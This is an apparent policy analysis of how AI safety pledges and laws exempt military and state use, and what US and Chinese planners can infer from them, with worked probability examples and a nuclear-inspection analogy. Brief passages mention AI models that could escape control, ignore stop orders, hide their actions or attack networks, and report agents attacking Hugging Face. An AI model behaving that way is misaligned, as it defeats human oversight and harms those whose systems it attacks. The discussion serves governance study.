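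A state that gave notice of withdrawal from the treaty on 10 January would remain bound until 1 May, and the Council would have to inform all its members and every signatory. Each party must also set up an independent body to oversee compliance. These are the strongest guarantees in any of the instruments discussed here, but they do not apply to armies.

### What California and New York require

California's Senate Bill 53 requires large AI developers to have safety frameworks that address "catastrophic risk", the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The definition excludes "lawful activity of the federal government", according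 to the copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A California Assembly analysis lists this exemption among the amendments to the bill.

If a federal cyber unit lawfully used an American model to shut down a foreign power grid, the damage could run to billions of dollars, and the developer would not have to consider it under its framework. The exemption covers only the US federal government, so the same attack by an allied government would still count.

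The law does cover government versions in one respect. A developer must publish a transparency report before it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, and "deploy" means making the model available to any third party, not only to the public. On a plain reading, that includes a model for the Pentagon, which Anthropic can leave out of its Risk Reports.

The published version may still contain little detail, because developers can redact whatever is necessary to protect US national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as secrecy permits. A federal contract may also take precedence where it conflicts with the state's rules.

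New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, similarly places duties on large developers, so it does not regulate how an agency uses the AI it buys.

Both states would have to change these laws in public. California also requires a company to publish and justify any material change to its framework within 30 days. A foreign government can therefore follow developers' promises quite closely, but it learns almost nothing about federal use.

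### The American memorandum of October 2024

President Biden came closer to regulating that use. On 24 October 2024 he signed a national security memorandum directing the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to adopt advanced AI models faster and to manage the risks. A companion document, the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*, set the rules for both. It applied to the agencies, whichever company had built the model.

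The framework contained a list of prohibited uses. Agencies could not use AI to:

- track or target people solely because they exercised constitutional rights such as free speech;
- infer a person's religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation or political identity from biometric data alone;
- estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained people;
- remove human involvement from actions critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

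"High-impact" uses were not prohibited, but they required testing, risk assessment and human oversight. An agency's chief AI officer could waive these safeguards if they would interfere with critical operations. Agencies had to keep inventories of high-impact uses, but outsiders had no right to inspect the inventories, and the memorandum had a classified annex.

The status of both documents has been uncertain since January 2025. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked the executive order that had commissioned the memorandum, and three days later he ordered a review of everything agencies had done under the revoked order. Neither of his orders named the memorandum. Hegseth's strategy of January 2026, which put speed first, is a better guide to the Pentagon's current practice than the 2024 list.

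A president can also replace a national security memorandum with a classified one. Foreign governments would then have no sure way to tell whether American officers still had to follow the 2024 framework.

Congress could make some of these limits harder to remove. Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, introduced two bills in June 2026 to preserve human accountability and judgement as the military adopts AI. Neither had passed by late November, according to Frudd (2026) in *Bessent*.

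### Declarations on military AI

The US government has also tried to set norms for other countries' armies. States that endorse its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy agree to ten measures, including reviewing military AI for compliance with international law, having senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, and being able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Nick Clegg cited the declaration when Meta opened its models to defence agencies.

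In November 2023, 45 countries joined a US-led declaration on responsible military use of AI (Wang, *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join*). They included Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, but not China. The declaration is a political promise with no inspections and no procedure for leaving. An earlier draft had a line on human control over nuclear weapons, but the November text does not.

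The other main effort is a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands began in 2023. The United States and China both endorsed the first summit's call to action. At the second, in Seoul in 2024, the United States endorsed the final document and China did not. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, neither signed the declaration. Only 35 of the 85 countries present did, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

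The United States changed its position by not endorsing the latest summit's text. Each summit produced a new text, so the country did not have to withdraw from the earlier ones. Its 2023 and 2024 endorsements remain on the record, and a reader who found only those would misunderstand American policy.

In a December 2021 position paper to the United Nations, China called on states not to seek absolute military advantage through AI and to keep weapons under human control. In a 2022 working paper for the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons, it separated unacceptable weapons from acceptable ones. It defined an unacceptable weapon as one that is lethal, works without human intervention throughout its task, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and can learn in ways that exceed human expectations.

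Very few weapons that an army would want fit that description. A drone swarm that picks its own targets doesn't fit it if an operator can call the swarm back. The PLA's request for software to control more than 80 aircraft at once therefore does not obviously conflict with China's paper. In any case, diplomats wrote the papers, and the PLA answers to the Central Military Commission.

Chinese officials have often repeated the general principle. In March 2026 defence ministry spokesman Jiang Bin responded to reports that the Pentagon was demanding unrestricted access to American companies' models. TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits* reports that he objected to "giving algorithms the power to determine life and death" and said all relevant weapons must stay under human control. Business Standard's *China Defence Minister Dong Jun urges nations to step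 up AI oversight* reports that Dong called in September for more risk assessment and for rules on AI. Neither official described a rule that the PLA follows.

### The nuclear statement of November 2024

On 16 November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Lima and "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024) reports that an official Chinese summary echoed the point. The promise is unusual because it covers the two states' own use of AI in a field as dangerous as nuclear weapons, and because both governments put it in writing.

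The promise covers only the decision itself. Suppose an AI system reads radar and satellite data, reports that missiles are on their way, and recommends a response to a leader who has a few minutes to choose. A human still decides, so both governments could say they had kept the promise. The American framework from the previous month was stricter because it also covered the steps that inform a president's decision.

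Neither country lets the other inspect its nuclear command systems, so the promise cannot be checked, and either government could abandon it without saying so. The promise is still fairly believable because both leaders have their own reasons not to let a machine start a nuclear war, but for the same reason it may have changed very little. The two countries did little more to cooperate on AI over the next eighteen months.

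### The US–China dialogue

Trump and Xi agreed at their Beijing summit in May 2026 to begin official talks on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has led the American side, said at the time that one aim was to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors". The company pledges similarly focus mainly on terrorists and criminals.

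A White House fact sheet on the September summit in Washington named the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and announced a channel for reporting incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese account added that "AI must be kept under human control". War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) compares the two accounts and notes that the arrangements have no means of enforcement or verification. It classes them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps to reduce misunderstanding like those the United States and the Soviet Union took in the Cold War.

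The incident channel seems meant mainly for accidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other systems in either country. Both governments would first need to make their own companies report such events, then agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, would also include deliberate attacks that use AI. Neither government seems likely to use the channel to report an attack by its own cyber forces.

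Separately, China's foreign ministry said the United States and China would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The ministry's one-page account gave few details.

By 11 November, Bessent was saying that the dialogue had begun. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that he expected the two sides to share good practice on testing models before release and on "keeping human judgment firmly in command".

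Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day Bessent announced an understanding on military use of AI. He told CNBC that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Later in the interview he said the agreement meant that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

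These versions would have very different effects. If humans must take part in any military decision, a ship's defence system that shoots down an incoming missile on its own would break the agreement, and both navies would have to change how they fight. If the rule covers only the decision to launch a major operation, armies already comply, because humans already make that decision, and an AI agent could still choose targets during the operation.

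The understanding appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, so no agreed text settles the question. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes an account by Xinhua, China's state news agency, which reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control" and did not mention military decisions. Trump and Xi did make a written promise about nuclear war in Shenzhen, where they and Russia's President Putin signed up to a joint declaration that it "cannot be won and must never be fought", according to News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026).

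Trump said he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", but neither government has explained how the understanding would work or who would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear rules on which decisions stay with people, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations.

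The understanding is good evidence that the United States wanted to be seen agreeing to human control of military AI. Treating it as a rule would be unwise until Beijing confirms the military part or the two governments publish a text.

| Instrument | Who is bound | How a government can drop it | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Companies and users in the EU, except for military, defence and national security purposes | By passing a new law in public | Civilian use, through regulators |
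| Council of Europe treaty | States that ratify it, but not in matters of defence | By formal notice, which takes at least three months | Civilian use, through each state's own overseer |
| California's SB 53 | Large AI developers | By passing a new law in public | Developers' frameworks and reports, with redactions |
| US memorandum and framework, 2024 | US defence and intelligence agencies | By a presidential order, which can be secret | Very little |
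| Political Declaration, 2023 | States that endorsed it, politically; not China | By ignoring it | What each state chooses to publish |
| REAIM declaration, 2026 | 35 states, politically; not the US or China | By ignoring it or not signing the next one | What each state chooses to publish |
| Nuclear statement, 2024 | The US and China, politically | By ignoring it | Nothing |
| Shenzhen understanding, 2026 | The US and China, by Bessent's account | No published text exists to withdraw | Nothing |

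### Why Washington and Beijing stay out of shared rules

The American reasons are mostly about keeping a lead. After the September summit, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that China wanted to stop American progress. He was not looking to open up American technology to China, he said, because "when you're leading, you don't open it up". In Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" but said he was open to "reasonable" safety rules. Bessent argues that American laboratories must stay ahead because their models are the best defence against attacks that use Chinese ones.

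This is a coherent reason to refuse limits on how fast American companies develop AI, but a weaker reason to refuse limits on its use. The United States could promise that a person will approve certain strikes without sharing a model or slowing down a laboratory, and Bessent said that the Shenzhen understanding had "nothing to do with competition".

Asia Times' *US, China at critical odds on future of military AI* (2023) cites a report by Breaking Defense, a trade publication, that an American president could not commit to a ban on military AI without Congress. This constitutional limit applies to a binding treaty, but presidents can make political declarations by themselves, as Biden did twice.

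China officially wants rules, but wants the United Nations to write them. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun repeated this when he welcomed the dialogue with Washington, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. At A Coruña, Chinese delegate Li Chijiang said China would not engage in an AI arms race and would keep its policy transparent, while continuing to build up AI in its armed forces. The UN talks on autonomous weapons work by consensus, so a government can support them for years with little risk that they will produce a rule it dislikes.

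In an article summarised by Geopolitechs, Beijing Daily reporter Jin Liang gave more specific reasons why China did not sign at A Coruña. He wrote that the wording on "responsible use" was vague, that the declaration would lock in the advantage of leading countries, and that China needed room to develop its own military AI while it caught up. This is a journalist's analysis in an official newspaper, not a government statement, and his account of American motives is predictably hostile. But he is frank about China's need to catch up, and his argument mirrors Trump's about the lead.

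Jin also names an obstacle that both countries face, which is that nobody can verify compliance with rules on military AI. Each side fears that it would keep its word while the other cheated. A satellite can photograph a missile silo, but it cannot show whether an officer read a list of targets before approving it or clicked through it in ten seconds. A software update can also make a drone that was under close human control fully autonomous overnight.

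Still, the difficulty of verification better explains why neither government would sign a binding treaty than why neither endorsed the A Coruña declaration. That declaration was voluntary and would have exposed no secrets. Both governments had endorsed a similar text three years earlier, when verification was no easier.

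## What a rival government can infer from a pledge that leaves the state out

The United States and China have kept their militaries out of almost every AI rule that an outsider could check. Each government must therefore decide how much it can learn from what the other's companies have promised. Suppose a planner in Beijing wants to know whether the United States is restrained in its military use of AI, meaning that it would keep people in charge of decisions to kill and would not let software attack the systems civilians depend on. She cannot see intentions, so she has to judge from acts, such as OpenAI signing the Seoul Commitments. For each act, she has to ask how likely it would be if the United States were restrained, and how likely if it were not.

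A rival government's planner can learn about the US government from OpenAI's signature only if OpenAI was more likely to sign under one kind of government than another. OpenAI had much the same reasons to sign either way, because the promise was good for its reputation and took nothing away from the Pentagon. The signature should therefore hardly change the planner's estimate, however sincerely OpenAI meant it.

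### Who pays for a broken promise

An observer can learn more from a promise that an insincere actor would lose by making. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways leaders create such losses. They tie their hands when they commit themselves in public, so that audiences at home will punish them if they back down. They sink costs when they spend money up front that they cannot recover, for example by mobilising troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, but he notes as a puzzle that this logic does not hold in every real case.

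*Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023), a CSET study, applies the idea of costly signals to AI and discusses two further kinds of cost. Installment costs are future costs that a state can't avoid, such as those of accepting continuing checks on its AI systems. Reducible costs are borne up front, but the state can offset some of them through its later conduct. The study lists public commitments to test AI models as a way of tying hands.

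A pledge constrains only whoever made it. If OpenAI released a model above its own risk threshold, the company would face criticism. If the Pentagon used the same model to pick targets and no officer checked the list, nobody would have broken the Seoul Commitments, and neither OpenAI nor the government would face consequences under them.

Keeping its two limits on the Pentagon hurt Anthropic. A company that cared little about the limits would probably have given them up, so the refusal is a credible signal about Anthropic. The planner learns about the US government from how the government responded.

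Reassuring a rival is also harder than threatening one. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use very powerful AI to destroy them. Spending money to look peaceful would not help much, because an aggressive state has even more to gain than a restrained one from not being attacked early. It would spend the same amount, wait until it was strong enough, and then break its word. A public promise works only if the state would lose more by breaking it than it would gain. The paper covers an extreme case, in which one country's lead in AI might let it dominate all the others. With ordinary military software the gains are smaller, so the loss of reputation might be enough to keep a state from breaking its promise.

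Intentions change. Officials leave, and those who stay may want different things once they have more power. A promise that was sincere in 2024 may therefore be poor evidence of intentions in 2027.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. The planner starts by thinking there is a 30 per cent chance that the other state is restrained. Among 100 states that look the same from outside, the planner would expect 30 to be restrained and 70 not to be.

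The rival government's analyst first sees a company pledge that leaves the state out. In this example, 30 of 100 states are restrained, and such pledges appear in 80 per cent of both groups, which is 24 restrained states and 56 unrestrained ones. Of the 80 states with a pledge, 24 are restrained, so her estimate stays at 30 per cent.

Suppose an analyst in a rival government thinks 30 in 100 states are restrained, and then sees one make a pledge that binds the state itself. If 60 per cent of restrained states would make that pledge but only 10 per cent of the others, 18 restrained states and 7 unrestrained ones would make it. Her estimate that this state is restrained therefore rises to 18 out of 25, or 72 per cent.

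Finally, the state might punish a company for keeping limits on military use. If 10 per cent of restrained states and 40 per cent of unrestrained ones would do this, 3 restrained states and 28 unrestrained ones would punish the company. Her estimate of the chance that the state is restrained falls to 3 out of 31, or about 10 per cent.

In general, if a restrained state would carry out the act with probability *a* and an unrestrained one with probability *b*, the new estimate of the chance that the state is restrained is 0.3*a* ÷ (0.3*a* + 0.7*b*). The table shows how much each result depends on the assumptions.

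| What the planner sees | Chance if restrained | Chance if unrestrained | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company pledge that leaves the state out | 80% | 80% | 30% |
| The same, if unrestrained states discourage such pledges | 80% | 60% | 36% |
| Pledge that binds the state | 60% | 10% | 72% |
| The same, if unrestrained states often make it because nobody can check | 60% | 40% | 39% |
| State punishes a company for keeping limits | 10% | 40% | 10% |
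| The same, if restrained states would also insist on control | 30% | 40% | 24% |
| State rejects the company's terms and buys elsewhere | 60% | 70% | 27% |

How far a pledge shifts the planner's estimate that a state is restrained depends only on how many times more likely a restrained state is to make it than an unrestrained one. A pledge that 6 per cent of restrained states and 1 per cent of the others would make is rare, but it still raises the planner's estimate from 30 per cent to 72 per cent.

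A rival government can also draw an inference when a state makes no pledge. Suppose the rival initially puts the chance that the state is restrained at 30 per cent. If 60 per cent of restrained states would bind themselves and 10 per cent of unrestrained ones would, the absence of a pledge lowers that estimate to 16 per cent. But restrained states may have good reasons not to bind themselves, such as the difficulty of checking whether rivals comply. If only 15 per cent of them would make the pledge, its absence lowers the estimate only to 29 per cent.

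The planner can combine the evidence from several acts as long as one act does not make another more likely for reasons unrelated to restraint. If a state binds itself and then punishes a company for keeping limits, her estimate ends up at 39 per cent, above where it started but far below 72. Changes of government also weaken the evidence. If there is an even chance that leaders she knows nothing about will take over before the promise matters, her 72 per cent falls to 51.

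### Would a restrained state also insist on control?

The calculation about punishment depends on how often a restrained government would also punish a company, and there are serious reasons to put the chance above 10 per cent. A government can intend to use AI carefully and still believe that elected officials, not a supplier, should set the limits. *The Non-Proliferation Trap* (2026), from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, adds that Anthropic itself had argued that advanced AI was too dangerous to spread freely. The US government could then reply that a private company should not control something so dangerous.

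This explains why a restrained state might reject Anthropic's terms, but it is a weaker explanation for the designation. Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) distinguishes the two. A buyer who dislikes a supplier's terms can go elsewhere, as the Pentagon did, but Hegseth also threatened a label that the government had previously kept for companies such as Huawei and Kaspersky. The planner should infer little from the decision to buy elsewhere, which almost any government would make, and more from the decision to punish the company.

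A rival government should look at what a pledge's limits cover. Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance protected only Americans, so Beijing had little to lose from its removal. The limit on fully autonomous weapons mattered much more to China, although the Pentagon said it did not intend to cross that limit.

The US government's later conduct makes the punishment harder to interpret. According to *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), the Air Force told many of the largest military contractors in mid-July to remove Anthropic's products from weapons and control software by 1 September. Within a month, they learned that they could disregard the instruction for now. Meanwhile, the National Security Agency was allowed to keep using Anthropic's Mythos model. A planner might reasonably blame a personal quarrel or poor coordination, either of which could also occur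 in a restrained state. That brings the two chances closer together and moves the estimate back towards 30 per cent.

Current and former officials cited in the same article said the government was testing whether Mythos could hack into highly protected foreign networks. This is more useful to a planner in Beijing than the dispute over contract terms, because it is evidence of what the US government wants to do with a model and it concerns networks like her own.

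### Readers who think the gap leaves nothing

Many Chinese commentators already dismiss the limits that companies set on military use. ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW* finds a common view that China settled the question years ago, since nobody there ever pretended that companies could set such limits. The business outlet TMTPost wrote that idealists like Anthropic end up under "the wheels of power". The Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US* finds similar arguments in official and semi-official media, where commentators held that companies can choose whether to join defence programmes but cannot dictate how an army uses the technology.

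Some of the commentators' evidence is poor. Several cited Anthropic's February decision to weaken its promise to pause training as proof that state priorities always defeat company ethics. But that promise concerned when Anthropic would stop developing new models, whereas the Pentagon's demand concerned what officers could do with existing ones. Chinese media also have an interest in making American governance look chaotic, as the Atlantic Council points out. The commentators do make a fair comparison, though. Washington has long warned that Beijing can compel Chinese companies to help its intelligence services, and foreigners can now ask whether Washington will compel American ones. An American analysis, CFR's *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, shares the concern and calls trust in the private sector's freedom from government influence critical.

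Chinese officials and researchers tend to judge the United States by what its armed forces do, and they can do so without consulting the Seoul Commitments. Defence ministry spokesman Jiang Bin called for human control of weapons and, in the same statement, objected to any country using a lead in AI "to pursue absolute military dominance", TRT World reported. Researchers at Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance pointed to the American military's repeated emphasis on "speed, execution, and scale".

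American officials appear to judge China in the same way. In March a Chinese reporter asked the foreign ministry about reports that the Pentagon was discussing AI tools to scan China's power grids for weaknesses. The reporter quoted a person familiar with the Pentagon's thinking, who called the plan a response to "what's coming out of China and the lack of guardrails". Spokeswoman Mao Ning replied that the United States was the leading source of instability in cyberspace, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks* (2026). If the anonymous source knew of the seventeen Chinese companies' promises, he or she evidently gave them little credit.

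Hsieh Pei-Shiue, of Taiwan's Institute for National Defense and Security Research, goes further. He argues that ethical limits influence companies and policymakers only in democracies, and compares them to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which restricted American missiles while China, outside the treaty, built up its own. On his view, an American official should infer nothing about the PLA from a Chinese company's promise. Singer's comparison of the Chinese and Seoul texts is more generous, but he was asking what the pledge revealed about how Beijing regulates companies, not about its army.

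A rival government can learn almost nothing from a company's safety pledge about how the company's own government will fight. It would be wrong to treat the omission of military use as proof of bad intentions, because the European Union's AI Act does the same, and the EU's members include neutral states as well as nuclear-armed France. Since such different governments make the same exception, it does not help to tell them apart.

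Some Chinese commentators credit Anthropic with sincerity. Xinzhi Observatory, a column on the Chinese site Guancha, argued that Amodei fears powerful AI in anyone's hands and has therefore drawn red lines against both China and the Pentagon. Amodei later called for Washington to curb China's AI capabilities, which probably made that argument less persuasive. Beijing's foreign ministry objected to the call (ABC News, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026).

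A rival may also treat companies as part of the state. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military analysts reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players. The analysts consistently saw the company's abilities as an extension of American state power, although DeepMind was a private firm based in London. A rival with this view might take a company's pledge as the state's own promise and feel deceived when the military ignores it. More probably, it would dismiss the pledge and consider only what the company's technology can do.

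### What pledges reveal about accidents

The planner may also worry that the other army's AI could go wrong by itself. A model might ignore an order to stop, hide what it is doing or attack the wrong network, and the victim could mistake the result for a deliberate act. The pledges are more useful for judging this risk, because armies get many of their models from the companies that signed.

The argument depends on the army and the public getting models from the same development process. A company tests a model for dangerous behaviour, as it promised, and corrects what it finds. The army then receives the corrected model or a version of it. Hegseth wanted new models within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time to build something different. The army also has no obvious motive to opt out of the testing and correction, since commanders don't want software that disobeys. Jiang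 Tianjiao of Fudan, quoted in Fudan Development Institute's *AI risks come to fore amid standoff with Anthropic*, said that current language models lack the predictability, robustness and safety that lethal autonomous weapons would need. Amodei gave the Pentagon much the same reason for his limit on weapons.

Suppose, for illustration, that a new model has a 20 per cent chance of some dangerous flaw, and that the company's tests catch three in four such flaws and never fail a sound model. A model that passes then has about a 6 per cent chance of being flawed. A rival government that believes the company keeps its testing promise can therefore worry less about the army's copy of the model.

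Changes to the government version can undo much of the reassurance from tests on the public model. If adapting a model for the army creates a new flaw in one case out of ten, the chance of a flaw rises from 6 to about 15 per cent, most of the way back to where it started. If it does so in only one case in fifty, the chance rises only to about 8 per cent, and the tests are still a good guide. The planner cannot tell which rate is closer to the truth, because the companies publish no comparison of the public and government versions.

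A model with relaxed refusals, such as one that discusses classified documents freely, may be just as willing to stop when an officer tells it to. But Understanding AI's *The Pentagon is making a mistake* warns that training an "amoral" Claude for military use could spoil its behaviour in unexpected ways, and cites a model that said it admired Hitler. The Internet Governance Project's *What Everyone Is Missing About Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026) traces the whole dispute to Anthropic's belief that safety belongs inside the model. If that belief is right, changing a model's behaviour for a customer also changes its safety properties, and someone would have to test it again.

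Nossel's *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and Claude's Split Personality* describes one Claude that follows firm ethical rules and another that will do almost anything the Pentagon asks. This overstates the difference, because Anthropic kept two limits, but if the split were that wide, a rival could learn very little about one Claude by studying the other.

The argument is weaker still for an army that adapts models without the developer. Patell and Guest note that anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply remove its trained refusals, so an observer would have to know that nobody had altered the model after testing. A PLA unit that downloads DeepSeek can remove its refusals. PLA-linked researchers also widely use distillation, training small models on a larger one's answers, according to *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026). A distilled model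 can pick up abilities from Claude or ChatGPT, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has tested it.

American analysts can download the same Chinese models that the PLA downloads and run their own tests, so they need not rely on a Chinese company's claims about the original, but they cannot examine any changes a military institute made to its copy. Chinese analysts cannot download the leading American models, which are closed, but they can read the long reports the companies publish on the public versions. OpenAI even disclosed that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. An embarrassing disclosure like this is better evidence than a clean test report, because a company that wanted only to look safe would have kept quiet.

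Shared development can also give a rival reason to worry. Hickey (2024), of OpenAI, argues in *The GPT Dilemma* that general-purpose models make it easy to turn civilian AI to military use, which makes another state's intentions hard to judge. If the tests on ChatGPT carry over to the Pentagon's version, so do the improvements in hacking and planning. A rival that trusts the shared-development argument therefore has more reason to see each civilian release as a military one.

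### Whether the exemption made the pledges possible

Perhaps companies and governments could agree on safety pledges only because the pledges did not restrict the state. Several facts fit this. The Council of Europe's treaty and California's SB 53 both contain exclusions for government activity, and lawmakers added California's by amendment. The Pentagon tolerated the companies' thresholds for biological weapons and hacking, and acted against a company only over limits on the Pentagon's own use of AI.

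The history of Anthropic's limits does not fit so well. The Pentagon used Claude under the same two restrictions before it objected to them, so an American government accepted narrow limits on the state, at least for a while. There is also no public record that anyone at Seoul proposed including armies and had to back down. The companies may never have considered it, because they were thinking about terrorists and accidents with their own products. "Only" is therefore too strong, although the exemption surely made agreement easier.

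If the account is right, a rival should expect governments to withdraw their support from any pledge that starts to limit them. Extending the Seoul text to military use would lose signatures or provoke the kind of pressure that Anthropic faced. But if a government left such a broader pledge in place, a rival would learn much more from it than from the present one. Narrow pledges are easy to obtain because they don't limit the state, which also makes them poor evidence about it.

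### Nuclear material that leaves inspection

Nuclear inspectors have worked with a military exemption for half a century. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect all their nuclear material in peaceful use. The treaty does not forbid non-explosive military uses, and *Naval Nuclear Propulsion and IAEA Safeguards* (Federation of American Scientists, 2017) explains that negotiators had naval reactors in mind. Paragraph 14 of INFCIRC/153, the model for inspection agreements, addresses these uses, as the Vienna research centre VCDNP (2023) describes.

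A state that wants to fuel a submarine under paragraph 14 has to go through several steps:

1. It informs the IAEA and gives an assurance that the material will not go into nuclear weapons.
2. It agrees with the agency on the period or circumstances in which inspections will stop. The agency does not approve the military activity or learn its secrets.
3. It keeps the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the material outside inspection.
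4. Inspections resume as soon as the material returns to peaceful use, a condition that Carlson (2021) stresses.

A neighbour can still learn a good deal from a nuclear safeguards agreement that exempts submarine fuel. The exemption lifts inspections of the fuel, but the state is still banned from using it in nuclear weapons. The neighbour also knows that the exemption is in use and roughly how much material it covers. If inspectors cannot account for all the material still under inspection, they can report it.

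This record is less impressive than it sounds because no state has yet used the paragraph. According to a paper circulated through the IAEA, there is no experience of withholding these inspections, and InDepthNews reports that nobody has defined which military activities qualify. Australia may provide the first case under AUKUS, its submarine agreement with Britain and the United States. The project would involve at least two tonnes of weapons-grade uranium, according to the paper. China has been among the plan's most vocal critics, and participants in a 2025 panel, whose remarks were also circulated to IAEA members, said it could damage the credibility of the whole inspection system. China thus treats a military exemption from nuclear inspections as a serious warning sign, while its own AI rules contain a military exemption.

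The United States, a recognised nuclear-weapon state, voluntarily opened its civilian nuclear facilities to the IAEA, except those with direct significance for national security, and its later agreement on wider inspections has a similar exclusion. These agreements showed other countries that American industry would accept the same burdens as their own industries. Nobody took them as evidence that the United States had no nuclear weapons. They stayed informative because everyone understood how little they covered. The position of AI companies in the United States and China is much closer to this case than to Australia's.

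AI has no equivalent of paragraph 14. No treaty contains a basic promise that would still apply inside the exemption, and no agency receives notice when a model passes into military use. The closest existing practices are the notices that Anthropic's policy and California's law require when a developer redacts a safety report. A rival might learn from these notices that a gap exists. Counting the models inside the gap would be much harder than counting uranium, because an army can copy a model in minutes. Patell and Guest think ruling out secret models might require tracking large amounts of computing power across a country.

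A government could still copy the part of paragraph 14 that does not depend on inspectors. It could declare how many models its forces run outside their suppliers' published tests, and promise that none of them will decide on the use of nuclear weapons. A rival could not verify the declaration, but a false one would embarrass the government if it were exposed. Exposure is a real risk in the United States, where a lawsuit has already made public hundreds of pages of the Pentagon's AI contracts. An outsider would be much less likely to expose a false declaration by China's Central Military Commission, so the same declaration from Beijing would be weaker evidence.
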